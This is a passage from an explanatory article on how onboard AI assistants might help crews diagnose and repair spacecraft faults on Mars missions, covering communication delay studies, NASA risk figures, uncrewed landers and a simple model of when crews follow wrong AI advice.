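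At present, crews in low Earth orbit hardly face this problem. Mikaelian describes Houston as having near-full command of the vehicle. Specialists watch each system, compare its behaviour with years of records, send many of the commands and write new procedures when the existing ones don't fit. During Apollo 13, carbon dioxide built up in the lander because its filters could not remove enough of it for three people over so long a period. Engineers on Earth worked out how to attach the command module's square filters with plastic bags, cardboard and tape, and read the instructions to the crew.

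Controllers could still send instructions like those to Mars, provided the crew had kept the air safe in the meantime. NASA's proposed division of work reflects this. Vera, in *From Space to Street*, suggests that onboard systems automate as much as they safely can, that the crew act as sensors and flexible problem solvers, and that Earth manage everything that isn't urgent. Applied to the carbon dioxide fault, the division might look like this:

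| Step | Near Earth today | Near Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Onboard alarms and controllers | Onboard alarms, with software that looks for slow trends |
| Keep the air safe | Onboard software, controllers and crew | Software starts a backup unit by a fixed rule; the crew can override it |
| Find the cause | Specialists study the data | Software ranks likely causes; the crew inspect the equipment |
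| Repair it | Controllers choose or write a procedure | The crew choose a stored procedure; software tracks the steps |
| Check the repair and plan ahead | Specialists on Earth | Earth, over the following hours and days |

Only the third and fourth rows call for much machine judgement. The second is the most urgent, but very few actions would help, so bounded autonomy is enough. The human-rating rules for deep space also already require a ship to perform critical functions without help from Earth.

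Finding the cause of an abnormal reading is hard to automate because high carbon dioxide, for example, could result from a stuck valve, a blocked fan, a faulty sensor or a crew member exercising near the sensor. An assistant can compare these possibilities with thousands of stored measurements faster than an astronaut can, but an astronaut can check the equipment directly, such as by feeling for airflow at the fan.

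NASA treats the loss of this ground support as one of the main threats to a crew. According to Buckland (2022), it rates the risk of a crew failing to handle an urgent problem as high both on the lunar surface and on Mars missions, because such a failure could kill the crew or end the mission. Buckland reports 35 problems that needed urgent diagnosis among 362 anomalies, an average of three per mission. The figures appear to be for Apollo, whose 11 crewed flights would give an average of 3.2. Those flights totaled about 104 days, so an urgent problem arose roughly every three days. Even at a tenth of that rate, a 900-day Mars mission would have about 30. The comparison is rough, since Apollo's ships were new and a Mars ship will have different equipment.

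NASA is still looking for ways to reduce the risk. In January 2026 it asked companies what AI they could offer to detect faults, diagnose them and plan a response without help from Earth, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions* (2026). The request for information doesn't commit NASA to anything, but it covers life support, power, avionics and propulsion, far more than the assistants tested so far have covered.

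### What happens when Earth answers late

Researchers have studied delayed support in orbit and in simulated missions. Natalie Kintz and colleagues reported in *Acta Astronautica* in 2016 on three astronauts on the International Space Station and 18 support staff, who did some tasks with normal communication and others with a delay of 50 seconds each way. The delay worsened the crew's well-being and the quality of communication, and increased stress and frustration. Interviews suggested that it caused most trouble in tasks that needed a lot of conversation with the ground, as an unfamiliar repair would. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study included only three astronauts and people rated their own performance. The delay to Mars can also be up to 26 times as long as the one tested.

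Delays of 50 seconds and 22 minutes may also be awkward in different ways. People still try to hold a conversation across a 50-second delay and interrupt each other. With a 22-minute delay, they have to send complete messages and carry on working, so a crew would need to learn a different way of working.

NASA can create longer communication delays in the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a habitat in Houston where four volunteers live for weeks on a simulated space mission. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, 2022) reports that researchers tested Daphne-AT both there and in the laboratory. A HERA crew must deal with a fault alongside other duties, while living with the same few people and little privacy. But the volunteers know that they can leave and that the air is safe. They may question an assistant's advice more calmly than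 a crew with a real fault, or question it less because a mistake won't hurt them.

### Mars crews and the AI of the future

*A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026) is a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. One appendix predicts that language models will run on computers aboard the ship, and suggests that AI agents could act as a "virtual team" of support staff for the crew. An agent is a program that takes actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions. The appendix lists navigation, predictive maintenance, health monitoring and mission planning among the possible uses of AI.

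A mistake could do much more harm in some of these uses than in others. An agent that rearranges a week's rock samples could have wide discretion, while one that changes the maintenance schedule for the oxygen supply could endanger the crew so gradually that nobody notices. The appendix describes expectations based on current trends and reports no trials of these agents with crews.

The National Academies warn that a learned system on another planet may meet conditions for which it had no training data, real or simulated. They suggest that it might then have to return to an earlier level of technological readiness, a scale that runs from a basic idea to proven use in flight. In practice, a crew would first have to realise that conditions had changed, and might then have to treat a tool that had worked for a year as experimental again.

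The National Academies also excluded crew health and medical operations from the committee's remit, so the report does not assess medical assistants. Its main recommendations include a recurring "Human-Agent Teaming Summit" on how people should work with robots and AI, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Human Exploration of Mars Gets a Science Strategy*.

### Crewed ships with nobody aboard

A crewed spacecraft may also have to operate with no one aboard between crews. Gateway, NASA's planned space station in lunar orbit, would have been the main example, because astronauts would have visited it only for short periods. In March 2026, NASA announced that it intended to pause Gateway "in its current form" and concentrate on a base on the lunar surface. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, was careful not to call the station cancelled, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Rolls Out New Moon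 Plan* (2026).

The landers still have to operate with no one aboard. NASA has turned Artemis III into a test of docking in Earth orbit in 2027 and plans to land astronauts in 2028. Deal (2026), in *NASA Shares Plans to Accelerate Artemis, Return to Moon*, reports that the agency was still working towards the Artemis III test in November. For the landing, NASA plans to send four people up in Orion. Two will stay aboard while the other two go down to the surface in a lander from SpaceX or Blue Origin.

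SpaceX's Starship would wait for the crew in Earth orbit, and Blue Origin's lander would wait in orbit around the Moon. Both would be close enough for commands from controllers to arrive within seconds whenever they have contact. An empty lander therefore needs good fault protection, but not software that can make difficult decisions. The lander will also be empty on the Moon if both astronauts go outside together, and it will be their only way back to Orion.

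On Artemis II, Orion's own engine sent the crew towards the Moon. Under the new plan, Starship, the lander, would dock with Orion and push both ships there. Even if all four astronauts sat in Orion during this burn, a fault in Starship's engine or software could kill them, so they would need some way to stop the burn or separate safely.

If the whole crew of a Mars mission went down to the surface, the ship for their return would wait empty in orbit for months, and the communication delay would prevent controllers on Earth from responding quickly to a fault. The astronauts on the surface might be able to command the ship when it passed overhead, but they could not go up to replace a pump. The software could take some risks it couldn't take with people aboard, such as letting the cabin grow cold to save power. It would also have to get the cabin ready before the crew returned, and its designers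 would have to decide how much equipment it could wear out in the meantime.

Robots like Astrobee could inspect the inside of an empty ship, and later perhaps make simple repairs. With no crew aboard, they couldn't hit anyone, but if a robot damaged the ship, nobody could repair it until the crew came back.

### When advice becomes control

An assistant can effectively control a spacecraft without sending it any commands. If a tired crew have ten minutes to respond to an alarm and no way to test the assistant's diagnosis, they will probably do what it recommends. NASA counts software as safety-critical if it can contribute to a hazard, so calling a program advisory doesn't exempt it from the strict requirements.

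Let *e* be the chance that the advice is wrong and *c* the share of wrong advice that the crew catch. The chance that they follow bad advice is

*e*(1 − *c*)

If *c* is zero, the assistant is effectively in charge. This simple version assumes that the crew never reject good advice and always solve the problem correctly once they catch an error. The assistant reduces mistakes if *e*(1 − *c*) is smaller than *q*, the chance that the crew would choose wrongly without it. The figures below are invented.

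| Kind of fault | Advice is wrong | Crew catch the error | Crew follow bad advice | Crew choose wrongly alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2% | 90% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Unfamiliar | 40% | 10% | 36% | 30% |

If nine faults in ten are familiar, withholding the assistant from a small crew would roughly double their mistakes, from 3.8 percent of cases to 7.5 percent. The assistant still makes them worse at handling unfamiliar faults, which concern NASA most. With these figures, the assistant does more harm than good overall only if a mistake with an unfamiliar fault is at least seven times as serious as one with a familiar fault, which could well be the case in life support.

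Engineers can improve the result by helping the crew catch wrong advice, even if the assistant's diagnoses become no more accurate. In the example, the crew need to catch only a quarter of the wrong advice about unfamiliar faults to do as well as they would alone. The assistant could show the measurements behind each diagnosis, list other possible causes and suggest a quick test to distinguish between them. It could also warn the crew when a fault is unlike anything in its training. Banerjee and colleagues propose something similar for Astrobee, whose planner would discard the network's guess when the obstacles looked unfamiliar.

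The order of actions also matters. When the carbon dioxide alarm sounds, the crew can start a backup unit before they accept any explanation of the fault, because starting it does little harm if the explanation is wrong. If the backup works, they have time to inspect the equipment and wait for mission control to check the assistant's diagnosis. If it doesn't, they may have to act on the assistant's advice before anyone can check it. A Mars crew would need to practise for that case before launch, including with an assistant that sometimes gives wrong advice.
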